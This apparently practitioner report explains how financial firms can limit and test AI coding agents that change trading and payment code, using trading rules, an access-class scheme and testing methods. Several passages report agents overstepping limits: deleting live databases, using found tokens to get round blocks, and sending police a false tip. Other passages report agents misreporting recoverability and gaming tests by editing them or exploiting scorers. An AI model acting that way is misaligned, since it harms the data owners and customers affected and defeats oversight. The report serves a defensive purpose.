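FINRA gives US brokers guidance on similar topics in Regulatory Notice 15-09, *Guidance on Effective Supervision and Control Practices*. FINRA drew its suggestions largely from problems it found in examinations and investigations, and it warns that a firm that adopts them all may still fall short of its legal duties. It also acknowledges that a firm with a reasonable programme of controls won't foresee every failure.

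| Subject | Rule 15c3-5 (US law) | RTS 6 (EU and UK law) | Notice 15-09 (US guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total exposure | Block orders beyond a credit or capital threshold | Block orders that threaten the firm's own risk limits | Monitor the firm's combined activity |
| Faulty orders | Limits on price and size; check for duplicates | Limits on price, value, volume and messages; automatic shut-off after repeated executions | Limits on outgoing messages |
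| Tests before release | No specific steps | Tests with each venue's systems; tests of behaviour away from live systems | Testing independent of coding, away from live systems |
| Release | No specific steps | A designated person authorises it; limits set beforehand | Approval suited to the change; a small pilot where feasible |
| Monitoring | Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff | Real-time watch by the trader and an independent function | Closer watch on accounts that new code affects |
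| Stopping | No specific steps | Immediate cancellation of any or all waiting orders | A way to disable an algorithm in very few steps |
| Review | Yearly, with the chief executive's certificate | Yearly self-assessment, which senior management approves | Periodic evaluation of controls |

RTS 6 has the most extensive requirements on who releases code. A person designated by senior management must authorise the deployment or substantial update of a trading algorithm. A designated person must also review every material change to the live trading environment before it is made, and larger changes require deeper review. The firm must record the date and nature of each material change, who made it and who approved it.

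These provisions predate coding agents, but they restrict what a firm can let an agent do. If a firm gives an agent standing permission to release whatever passes the tests, no designated person authorises each substantial update. The record must also name a person, so if an agent wrote the change, the firm must decide whom to name. The engineer who instructed the agent is the obvious candidate.

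ESMA's definition of a material change leaves a firm limited room to avoid much of this by classing an agent's changes as minor. Any modification is material if it may alter an algorithm's behaviour, its risk profile or its compliance with the rules. ESMA's examples include new routing mechanisms, different thresholds, changes to the kill switch and a replacement data feed. The change to Example A's router is clearly material, while a correction to a label on an internal screen is not.

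ESMA also warns that small changes can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The warning is about recalibration, in which a firm repeatedly adjusts an algorithm's settings, but it applies equally to coding agents. An agent could make thirty small edits to a router in a month, each too minor to require a retest, and leave it behaving quite differently from the version someone last approved. A firm can guard against this by comparing the current code with the last fully tested version instead of with the previous edit.

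#### Tests and first use

RTS 6 requires firms to run conformance tests, which show whether a firm's system works properly with a particular venue's matching system and handles that venue's data correctly. The firm must repeat them before each material update. Separate tests must show that the algorithm does nothing unintended and keeps working when markets are under stress.

Once a year the firm must also run its systems at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. A router could pass this stress test while sending the wrong orders, because the test measures capacity. But the test also covers the firm's controls and monitoring, so it should expose a risk monitor that falls behind on busy days, as Knight's did.

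Before an algorithm goes live, the firm must limit the number of securities it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions and the number of venues it uses. In its introduction to the regulation, the Commission calls for these limits to be cautious. They reduce the damage from a fault that testing missed. Knight's 212 orders left it with trades in 154 companies. If Knight had allowed the new kind of order in only five companies' shares on the first day, the faulty server could have traded only those five.

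#### Live trading

RTS 6 requires a control against almost exactly the fault that Knight had. After a preset number of repeated executions, the system must disable the strategy until a designated member of staff turns it back on. ESMA's briefing adds that firms should apply limits to both the parent order and each child order, and check that the child orders together do not exceed the parent. ESMA's stated reason is to prevent loops in the executing algorithm. ESMA (2026) describes the briefing as a non-binding tool, so this expectation is weaker than law.

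RTS 6 allows a firm to send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. A coding agent that meets a blocked order while testing a fix should therefore not raise the limit to see whether the fix works.

While the firm is sending orders, the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function must both monitor it, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of the event. In Example A, the router buys $12.5 million of shares, almost a third of the broker's capital, in five seconds and before anyone has read the alert, so an alert can't replace an automatic block when a fault is this fast.

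The kill function must let a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all venues. ESMA has explained that a single decision by the firm should be enough to withdraw them. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order, because otherwise it could only cancel everything. Cancelling orders would not have been enough at Knight, because the router kept sending new ones. RTS 6 covers shutting down the algorithm itself in a separate article on business continuity arrangements, which the firm must test every year.

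The yearly self-assessment involves more people than the American certificate does. The risk management function writes a validation report, the internal audit department checks it if the firm has one, and senior management approves it. ESMA expects firms to state whether they comply with each article of the regulation. Unlike Knight, a firm that did this would at least notice if it lacked a required control.

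### How ten firms apply the standard

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) is the best recent account of what firms do in practice. The regulator chose ten principal trading firms (firms that trade with their own money) of various sizes. It read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, then requested data and held meetings where it needed a closer look.

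All ten firms had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. Many ran those controls on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm's own gateway. The firms also introduced algorithms slowly and in phases, starting with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Many gave an algorithm that had been in use for years the same review as a new one before they let it trade in another market.

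Some firms had gone further in ways that would suit agent-written code. A few required a senior manager to approve every change, material or not. Others reviewed past changes for any that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial. Many kept an inventory of what each algorithm was supposed to do, who owned it and who was allowed to operate it. A reviewer can check an agent's change against that description instead of relying only on the agent's own account.

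The weaknesses were mostly in testing, records and ownership. Some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few market conditions, and firms that used outside suppliers' algorithms relied on the suppliers' tests. Some firms had no written deployment procedure, and many of these also lacked clear owners for important parts of the process. Some had never properly written down what counted as a material change, and some had not documented who was responsible for the controls on orders. Compliance staff at some firms did not understand those controls well.

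These firms' controls were strongest at the point where orders reach the market. The firms were weaker at recording changes and assigning responsibility for them, and coding agents will add to that work. A firm that already can't say who owns its deployment process won't find it easier if agents increase its changes from thirty a month to three hundred.

Ten firms are a small sample, and the FCA describes its results with words such as "most" and "some" instead of numbers. It relied largely on the firms' documents and on meetings with them, so the review is better evidence of whether firms had written down their procedures than of how the controls would perform in an emergency. Self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018, which also found weaknesses in the documentation of development and testing.

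### What regulators have said about AI agents

US regulators have so far applied their existing rules to AI agents. FINRA warns in *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user intended, mishandle sensitive data or lack industry knowledge. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, how to track its actions, what limits to place on its behaviour and where to have a person in the loop. Each firm has to answer these questions itself, and the report doesn't specify whether a broker may let an agent release code to a live router.

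FINRA suggests that firms using generative AI of any kind might store prompts and outputs, and record which model version they used and when. For a coding agent, those logs could show what an engineer asked for and what the agent produced, which helps to tell whether a fault came from the instruction or from the agent's response to it. The version matters because the same instruction can lead to different code after a supplier updates its model.

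Ruppert's article also creates no new requirements. He observes that firms are moving from talking about agents to using them in a limited way. He adds that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees, and perhaps the predictability that supervisors usually assume. An experienced developer may know not to touch the router on the morning an exchange changes its systems, even if that rule isn't written down. An agent will not know this unless someone writes it down or builds it into the deployment tool.

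US banking regulators' 2026 guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from relying on a faulty model or misusing a sound one, excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank therefore can't use it as a standard for judging a coding agent, but the guidance presumably still covers an ordinary pricing model whose code was written by an agent.

ESMA addresses AI more directly, but mainly AI that takes part in trading. In its briefing, ESMA acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically mentions AI. It recommends that firms cover their use of AI in the yearly self-assessment and be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions. It also notes that the EU's AI Act does not currently classify AI-based trading as high-risk. That classification would bring stricter obligations, and the EU reviews the list of high-risk uses every year.

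This part of the briefing may not cover coding agents at all. Suppose an agent rewrites a router so that it splits orders by a fixed formula. The finished router contains no AI and always makes the same decision from the same data. The sections on material changes, testing and authorisation still apply in full, and they are more useful here than what ESMA wrote about AI.

### Who is outside the rules

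Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers, not their customers. A hedge fund that trades through a broker has no duty under the rule to test its algorithms, and neither does a person who runs a home-made trading bot, though the broker's checks still apply to their orders. If a coding agent leaves a fault in the fund's software, the broker's controls are the only ones the rule requires.

Those controls exist mainly to protect the broker and the market, so a customer can lose a great deal without reaching any of the limits. If a bot repeatedly buys and sells shares with the whole of a $50,000 account and loses 0.1 per cent on each round trip, about 40 per cent of the money is gone after 500 round trips. The bot never exceeds the broker's credit threshold if that threshold counts only open positions.

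The protection is even weaker when orders pass through two brokers. The rule binds only the broker with direct access to the exchange, so it doesn't cover a first broker that sends all its orders through a second. According to the SEC's staff, the second broker sets its credit threshold for the first broker as a whole, not for each of its customers. The second broker may ask the first for assurances that it limits its customers individually. The orders from one person's faulty bot could be far too small to breach a threshold that covers thousands of people.

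European law has similar rules for customers with direct electronic access, who send orders under their broker's trading code. The broker must apply its own limits to those orders, separately from any that the customer applies, and only the broker may change them. It must also assess a customer's systems and controls before granting access and every year afterwards. If the customer is not an investment firm under MiFID II, the broker alone answers to the regulator for the customer's compliance. An investment firm also remains fully responsible when it buys software, so it can't pass its duties to the company that supplies its coding agent.

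Rule 15c3-5 covers securities traded on an exchange or alternative trading system, including shares, bonds and options on shares, but not ordinary futures or options on futures. Because it is limited to securities, it also doesn't cover a crypto venue where nothing that trades is legally a security. RTS 6 applies only to what MiFID II defines as financial instruments. A trading firm could run the same agent-written program on a stock exchange and a crypto venue, and have a legal duty to limit its orders only on the stock exchange.

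Neither set of rules covers payments firms, because a payout is not an order to trade. The firm in Example B instead has duties under payment law and the rules of its networks. It could still borrow the two financial checks in paragraph (c)(1). A limit of $4 million on total daily payouts would allow the usual $3 million and stop most of a repeated run, and a check for duplicates would catch the second payment to each of the 400 people.

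## Limiting what a coding agent can change and reach

The trading rules largely leave a firm to decide what a coding agent may open, edit and run, and the firm should do so before giving the agent its first task. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, advises banks to establish the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. When code moves money, the consequences of an error depend mainly on how much money it could move and whether the firm could get it back.

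### Four classes of system

A firm can estimate how much money a fault could move by multiplying the rate at which a system sends money by the time people would need to notice and stop it. For the router in Example A, with a two-minute delay, the estimate is $300 million. A firm should classify each system as if the limits beyond it had failed. Counting a working $20 million threshold would make the router look much safer for an agent to work on alone, but a limit may not work. Knight's $2 million account limit, for example, could not stop an order.

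Some faults are also much easier to undo than others. Suppose an agent's change at the payments firm in Example B credits sellers with the wrong balances. The firm can correct its own ledger if someone notices before the next payout. After the payout, it would have to recover the money from the sellers.

These two measures suggest four classes. Neither Rule 15c3-5 nor RTS 6 prescribes these classes, and a firm could reasonably define them differently. In the table, merging means adding a proposed change to the main code.

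| Class | Typical systems | Read | Propose | Merge | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No money | Internal web pages, documents, reports that no trading or payment decision relies on | Yes | Yes | Once tests pass | Once tests pass |
| Recoverable money | Fee calculations, sellers' balances before payout | Yes | Yes | After a person approves | After a person approves |
| Live money | Order routers, payout and retry code, price feeds | Yes | Yes | No | No |
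| Controls | Risk limits, kill switches, release rules, the tests that judge the agent's work, credentials | Yes, except credentials | As a written suggestion | No | No |

The recoverable class needs a ceiling, because a firm may not be able to correct a very large mistake in time. The broker in Example A might set the ceiling at 1 per cent of its capital, or $400,000. Code that sends final payments belongs in the live-money class even if each payment is small, because repeating one run of Example B's small payouts would cost $3 million.

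The release tool should look up a change's class from the location of the changed files. Otherwise an agent, or an engineer in a hurry, could describe the change in a way that puts it in a lower class. A change that touches two classes takes the stricter one. Shared code takes the strictest class of the systems that use it, so a date library used by both an internal web page and the order router gets the router's class. The length of an edit should not affect its class, since changing one configuration value can redirect every order.

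Under the last row of the table, an agent asked to make Citigroup's January 2021 change could find the duplicated checks in the order router and explain which ones seem safe to remove, but an engineer would have to write the change. Some engineers will find this too strict, and the engineer writing the change might still make Citigroup's mistake. But the agent can't weaken the controls between its own work and the market.

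### Why a written instruction is not a limit

Pasting the table into the agent's instructions doesn't enforce it. The model's output also depends on the task, the error messages and everything else it has read, so it may still produce a forbidden command. A permission can stop that command from running because a separate program checks the agent's credential and refuses whatever the credential doesn't cover, regardless of why the agent issued the command.

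In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a software development platform. According to Fortune, the agent deleted his live database despite his freeze on all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told him that the platform's rollback function would not work, but he recovered the data by hand. Most of this account comes from Lemkin's social media posts. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted live data, and said this "should never be possible". Replit then began separating development databases from live ones automatically.

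In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations and payments. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says it was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when a credential failed to match. According to SOFX's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup’s Entire Database in Nine Seconds* (2026), the agent then searched for a way forward and found an access token in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token to manage web domains, but it also worked for everything else at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The agent used the token to delete the database and backups on the same storage volume, causing a 30-hour outage.

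The agent's instructions had prohibited destructive actions. This detail and the account of the agent's steps come from Crane, but Railway confirmed the deletion and acknowledged that its tokens had no restrictions on what they could do. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway recovered the data within days. In a forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, Railway's staff explained that deletions through the company's website already had a grace period. The agent had used a different interface, which had none. Citigroup's limit on share of daily volume had a similar gap.

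Replit's agent later wrote that it had panicked, and the agent at PocketOS listed the rules it had broken. These statements are weak evidence about the cause, because a model writes them afterwards in answer to a question. Replit's agent had already been wrong about whether Lemkin could recover his data.

#### Amazon's disputed outage

In December 2025, a tool that shows Amazon cloud customers their spending failed for 13 hours in a region of mainland China. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had deleted and recreated the live system on its own initiative. Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The Stack quotes Amazon as saying that an engineer was using a role "with broader permissions than expected". It also quotes a senior employee who told the Financial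 Times that engineers had let the agent work without intervention and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

The cause remains in dispute because the employees are anonymous and Amazon is defending its own product. Even the number of outages is unclear. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected its cloud business entirely false, but The Decoder reports Amazon as saying that a second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". The dispute makes it harder to estimate how often agents make mistakes, but it matters less for access, because Amazon itself says the engineer's role allowed more than intended. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, though The Stack points out that it didn't specify who counts as a peer.

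A similar argument followed in March 2026, after outages of Amazon's website and app. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

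#### Instructions that were incomplete or false

An agent can also cause harm without breaking any instruction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, during a test on real websites, sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder through their website. Its instructions, quoted from the report in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions is bound to miss some, whereas a credential that permits only a few named actions blocks everything else by default.

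Most of the behaviours in Anthropic's report were what the company calls persistence, where Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task as given. Claude Mythos 5, for example, found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server directly. In another case, it took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and searched the agency's database without paying the fee. Crane describes much the same sequence at PocketOS, where an agent met an obstacle, searched, and used a credential that somebody had left accessible.

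Philadelphia's police confirmed the false tip. Anthropic is the only source for the other cases and for the judgement that they had "minimal real-world impact". It has a reason to play down its models' faults, but it also published cases that nobody outside the company seems to have known about. Anthropic trains these models and could have relied on better instructions, but in response it cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet until it could show that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

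An agent's instructions are sometimes false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Its instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A coding agent at a broker could be in the same position if its instructions described a simulated exchange while a settings file still contained the live exchange's address. Nolan reports a milder case, in which an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, asked Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation could not distinguish the live system from duplicates it was supposed to clean up, and it destroyed the live system.

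#### How often agents use an opening

None of these cases gives a failure rate for coding agents at financial firms. After finding its four incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Such events therefore look very rare, but in many of the transcripts the model probably had no opportunity to reach an outside system. When an opportunity exists, the rate can be high. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* describes a test by the security firm Aikido, which simulated a gym whose server didn't enforce its own rule on how early customers could book. The agent got round the rule in nine of ten runs, and in two of them it also cancelled another simulated customer's reservation. Ten runs of one task are a small sample, but a firm would be unwise to assume that its own agent won't exploit a similar flaw.

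### Technical limits on access

An agent should log in under its own identity, not an engineer's. An engineer who supports live systems may need permission to restart or delete them, and an agent using that engineer's login has the same permission even for small tasks. With separate identities, the firm can give the agent fewer permissions, and the logs show whether the agent or the engineer acted. In an emergency, the firm can also shut the agent out without locking out the engineer who has to fix the problem. It is better still to give each job its own identity, so that an agent working on Example B's retry logic has no access to customer records.

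Credentials should be narrow and should expire quickly. A token works for whoever holds it, and the PocketOS token was dangerous because it worked for every operation. A token that could change only domain settings could not have deleted a database. Expiry reduces the risk from forgotten tokens in old files. According to daily.dev, Railway's new connection for agents uses short-lived tokens with limited consent in place of long-lived ones stored on disk. But expiry does little once an agent has a working token that is too broad. A 15-minute token with the same permissions would still have allowed the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds, and the router in Example A can send $2.25 billion of orders in 15 minutes.

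The agent's development environment should contain no live keys. The agent can use any credential it finds in a file it can read, not just those the firm deliberately gives it. Before the agent starts, automatic scans can search the repository, its history and the machine's settings files for tokens. The machine should also have no network route to the exchange or the bank, so that the agent cannot reach either with a key the scan missed. The agent can instead use a simulated exchange or a payment network's test service.

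The firm should enforce the network restriction outside the agent's own tools. Anthropic's October report describes Claude using link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. A machine-wide restriction that permits only a short list of destinations would apply to every program the agent runs.

Risk limits, release rules and the tests a change must pass should sit in a separate repository that the agent's identity can't write to. The release tool should take them from there and ignore any copies in the agent's pull request. The agent can still add tests but can't make a failing change pass by editing the required ones. The same protection must cover configuration values, which Citigroup's traders could change without a software release.

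For Example A, the broker might create an identity that can read the router's code and submit proposed changes, with a credential that expires after an hour. The agent's machine could reach only the repository, the test server and a simulated exchange. If the agent then ignored all its instructions, it could still write a bad change but could not put it into live use.

Two weaker safeguards are useful additions. The first is asking the user before the agent takes certain actions. Claude Code has settings for this, but they are a soft block because the user can switch the question off, and Nolan notes that some programmers let the agent act alone to save time. The second is an automatic monitor. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such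 a monitor has to recognise an action as bad, so it can miss kinds of bad action that nobody anticipated.

Technical limits also fail when people configure them wrongly. Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model broke through its sandbox, a closed environment for running the agent's commands. It did find that models had exploited configuration errors, though none of these led to a break-in elsewhere. This is encouraging, but it is one company's check of its own systems. Software flaws can also let an agent get past the limits. On one university's server, Claude Mythos Preview found a script with a security flaw and used it to run its own commands. A firm should therefore test these controls by trying forbidden actions with the agent's actual credential, such as deleting a test database or raising a dummy limit, and confirming that the system refuses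 each one.

### What four banks allow

PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) compares four banks that take different approaches to coding tools. Goldman Sachs used to urge its bankers and traders to write their own applications but now reserves Claude Code and GitHub's coding tools mostly for engineers and quantitative staff. The Japanese bank MUFG built its own alternative to Claude Code. BNY runs more than 400 AI-enabled applications through Eliza, a central platform with its own controls. Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds them responsible for the code they commit.

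Goldman's policy, updated in October 2026, restricts who may use an agent. That would help in a case like Lemkin's, where the user was an entrepreneur trying out a new tool. But Amazon's outage and Grigorev's deletion involved engineers, who would have kept their access under Goldman's rule. An engineer's agent may be more dangerous, because engineers tend to hold more powerful credentials. The rule therefore complements limits on what the agent can reach but can't replace them.

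A central platform like BNY's lets a bank set permissions once for all its staff. The figure of 400 applications doesn't show how many of them write code or are involved in payments. MUFG's approach gives a bank more control over where the agent runs and what it records, but an in-house agent with an unrestricted token could delete a database as quickly as Cursor did. Deutsche Bank's rule determines who is accountable for a change, but not whether the change can go live.

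### The cost of tight access

Goldman's restriction has made work slower again for the affected teams, which have no internal replacement for the tools, and has annoyed some staff. Cornelißen (2026), in *Goldman Sachs*, drawing on a Bloomberg report, writes that traders had used the tools to monitor clients' trading flows and to produce text and charts. Cornelißen considers the bank's reasons thin and thinks the real problem lies in rules and training. Harrison (2026), in *Goldman’s shift on AI highlights the gap between prototype and production*, thinks there are good reasons to take such tools away from traders and bankers and expects more institutions to do so. Both are opinions, and neither author measures the time lost or the faults avoided.

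Sorting changes into classes makes it easier to limit the extra engineering time. Suppose a firm's agents produce 300 changes a month, 30 of which touch live money or controls, and each of those 30 takes an extra two hours of an engineer's time to merge and deploy. That adds 60 hours a month, less than half of one engineer's working time. Applying the same rule to all 300 changes would take 600 hours, or nearly four engineers. The two hours are an assumption, but the tenfold difference depends only on the share of changes in the stricter classes.

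Staff may also find ways around tight access. A trader who loses an approved tool could paste code into a personal account at home or build the same thing in a spreadsheet, leaving the firm with no logs and no control over the agent. There is no public evidence that this has happened at Goldman. Engineers also take shortcuts, such as saving a long-lived token in a file to avoid signing in again, which recreates the PocketOS problem. If staff evade strict rules, the firm could end up worse off than it would with looser rules that they follow.

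The best way to keep people from bypassing these limits is to make permitted access quick. The firm can issue short-lived credentials automatically when a task starts, so that nobody has a reason to save one. Traders who want to monitor clients' flows could have an agent that works on a read-only copy of the data, with no connection to the order system. The firm should still check how they use the results. A chart for a presentation belongs in the no-money class, but if traders use a model of the desk's positions to decide how much to sell, an error in the model can lead to a bad order, just as an error in the router can.

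## Testing the code before release

Under the limits described above, a coding agent can't release a bad change, but it can still write one, so the firm needs tests to find out whether a change is bad. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09* suggests testing that the core parts of a trading algorithm work as intended and have no unintended consequences. Unintended consequences are much harder to test for, because they include whatever the person or agent who wrote the change didn't think of. At Knight, the new function worked as intended on seven servers, while the old function lost the money on the eighth.

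### Unit tests and invariants

A unit test runs one small piece of code on an input with a known right answer. For a router, it might check that a 1,000-share order splits into 400 shares for one exchange and 600 for another. Unit tests are fast enough for an agent to run after every edit, and they show when a change breaks something that used to work. But they cover only the cases that somebody wrote down, and they test each piece separately. When Knight moved its fill counter in 2005, a unit test of the counter could have passed because the counter still added correctly, even though Power Peg no longer received the result.

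An invariant is a statement that must stay true whatever the program does. The tester writes it once, and a tool then generates thousands of inputs and checks the invariant after every step. This method is called property-based testing. The most useful invariant for an order router is:

*filled quantity + open child quantity ≤ parent quantity*

The filled quantity is the number of shares the exchanges have reported as traded. The open child quantity is the number of shares in child orders that could still trade. An order remains open until the exchange confirms that it has filled or been cancelled.

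Suppose a customer in Example A orders 1,000 shares at $50. The router sends child orders of 100 shares, worth $5,000 each, and waits for each to fill before sending the next. The agent's change has left the router's own fill count stuck at zero, so the router always calculates that it has 1,000 shares left to buy.

| Event | Filled | Open | Filled plus open | Router's own fill count | Invariant |
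|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router sends child order 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | Holds |
| Order 1 fills | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | Holds |
| Router sends child order 10 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | Holds |
| Order 10 fills | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | Holds |
| Router sends child order 11 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 0 | Broken |

The router breaks the invariant as soon as it sends the first excess order, before that order fills. At 500 orders a second, this happens 20 milliseconds after the first order, with $5,000 at risk. A test simulates the exchange, so no money is at risk. The same comparison can also check live orders.

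The test must take the filled quantity from the exchange's reports. If it used the router's own count, the total would never rise above 100 shares, and the test would pass no matter how many the router bought.

Generated inputs also expose timing faults that people rarely think to test. Suppose 600 shares of a 1,000-share order have filled and the other 400 are open at one exchange. The router sends a cancellation for those 400 and immediately orders 400 from a second exchange. If the first exchange fills its order before the cancellation arrives, and the second order also fills, the customer gets 1,400 shares. The invariant breaks as soon as the router sends the second order, because the first is still open.

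A router that never sends anything also satisfies this invariant, so the firm needs a second property, for example that every parent order eventually fills, lapses or is cancelled. TLA+, a language for describing and checking system designs, can express both kinds of property with its "always" and "eventually" operators (Wayne 2026, *What TLA+ can and can't check*). For Example B, a suitable "always" property is that the total paid to a seller never exceeds what the firm owes that seller.

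Agents can help find such properties. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) describes an agent that infers properties a piece of code should have, then tests the code on generated inputs. The agent found bugs in widely used packages, including NumPy and Pandas, and developers have fixed several. The researchers validated the bugs extensively by hand before reporting them. A firm would need similar checks, because an agent that infers a property from faulty code may treat the fault as intended behaviour.

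### Replay, simulation and conformance tests

A replay test feeds the router the orders and prices recorded on a past trading day. If the old and new versions process the same day's data, the firm can list every order they handle differently. Before the test, an engineer should write down which orders the change is meant to affect, so that any other difference needs an explanation. Replay is also a good way to check a month of small edits by an agent against the last fully tested version.

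Recorded prices don't change in response to the router's orders. A faulty router could buy $150 million of shares in a replay without moving the price, whereas Knight's buying appears to have pushed prices up. A replay also contains only past events. The exchange's new scheme opened on 1 August 2012, so a recording from July would have contained none of its orders, and a replay of it would probably never have started the old function.

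A simulated market can include events that no recording contains. The tester can make prices fall by 10 per cent in a minute, double the number of messages or let the router's own orders move the price. Some of the firms in the FCA's review combined invented scenarios with recorded periods of stress, and some added new episodes soon after they occurred. The simulation's weak point is its assumption about how other traders will respond, which testers can check only by making small pilot trades in the real market. A simulation is therefore more reliable for testing whether an invariant holds under stress than for predicting how much a fault would cost.

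European and UK rules require conformance tests, which the FCA notes differ considerably between venues. Some firms run many more than the venue requires. A pass shows that the exchange can process the router's messages, but not that the orders are the ones the customer wanted. The exchanges accepted the orders behind Knight's 4 million trades, so those orders would probably have passed a conformance test too.

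### Fault injection

Some faults stay hidden until something else fails. Citigroup's default price of minus 1 mattered only because a data feed was down. Fault injection means deliberately causing such failures in a test environment to see what the software does.

**Stale or missing data.** The tester freezes the price feed while the simulated market keeps moving, then repeats the test with the feed switched off. The tester should check that the software stops or refuses to act on the price, not just that it doesn't crash.

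**Lost messages.** For Example B, the simulated bank makes all 20,000 payouts but withholds 2 per cent of its replies. Correct code pays out $3 million in total, while the agent's faulty code pays out $3.06 million. The test must add up the money leaving the simulated bank, because the firm's own records might show only one successful payment to each seller.

**One server on old code.** The tester runs eight copies of the router, leaves one on the previous version and sends each copy every type of order. Knight had only four combinations to test (old or new code, with or without the flag). Testing the dangerous one, old code with the flag, would also have shown that rollback was unsafe.

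These tests can find only the failures that somebody thinks to cause. A firm can start with its own past incidents and those that regulators have published. It can then go through its components one by one, as the SEC's Daniel Hawke advised, and make each one stop, fall behind or send the same message twice.

### Keeping the tests apart from the agent

FINRA recommended in 2015 that firms keep testing independent of coding, at a time when people did both jobs. The separation matters more when an agent writes the code, partly because the same agent often writes the tests within minutes, based on the same interpretation of the task.

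If an agent misunderstands what the code should do, the tests it writes will confirm the mistake. The agent in Example B took a missing reply to mean that the payout had failed. Asked for a test, it might withhold a reply and check that the code sends a new instruction, and the code would pass. Someone who started from the requirement to pay each seller once would write a test that fails if the code sends a new instruction.

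Agents also sometimes pass the tests without doing the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by changing the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, so that an agent could pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time on one set of tasks based on real software projects. Among other methods, models edited the tests and wrote special cases for the test inputs. Hiding the tests reduced the pass rate to almost zero but made it harder for models to complete legitimate tasks. Making the tests read-only was a compromise that let agents use the tests but not change them.

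METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 on tasks that could be completed honestly. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 exploited the scoring system in 39 of 128 attempts (30 per cent) at one set of research engineering tasks. In one case, the model's program found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, and returned it as its own. On a broader set of tasks, the rate was 8 in 1,087, or less than 1 per cent. METR thought the rates differed partly because o3 could see all of the scoring code in the first set.

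Code can also be inadequate even when it passes its tests legitimately. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked open-source maintainers to review agents' changes that had passed a popular benchmark's tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half. The agents could not respond to comments, as human developers normally can, so the figure overstates how much of their work would ultimately be unusable.

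These percentages don't measure how often agents would fail at a broker, because the *ImpossibleBench* tests were deliberately wrong and GPT-5 and o3 have since been replaced by stronger models. But the first two studies both found that access matters, and a firm controls access. Besides the required tests that the agent can read but not edit, the firm should keep a set that the agent never sees and use it to decide whether the change may proceed to approval.

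The hidden tests remain useful only if their results reveal little. An agent that can submit a change fifty times and read a detailed error message each time will learn most of what the tests contain. The release server could instead report which requirement failed, without revealing the input that caused the failure, and send the change to an engineer after a few failures. Invariants work well here because the server can generate new inputs for every run, so the agent has no fixed answers to copy.

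Whoever writes the hidden tests should work from the requirement, without first reading the agent's code. A second agent could draft the tests, but if it uses the same model and instruction as the first, it may misread the instruction in the same way. An engineer still needs to confirm that the tests match what the firm wants.

FINRA also suggests periodically evaluating the test controls. One way is to plant a fault and see whether the tests catch it. For example, an engineer could delete the line that updates the router's fill count from a test copy of the code. If every test still passes, the firm would probably miss Knight's fault as well.

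### The Moonwell loss

Moonwell is a lending protocol, a blockchain program that lends cryptocurrency against collateral. If a borrower's collateral loses too much value, anyone can repay part of the loan and take collateral in return, which is called liquidation. The protocol gets its prices from feeds called oracles, so borrowers can lose their collateral within seconds if a price is wrong.

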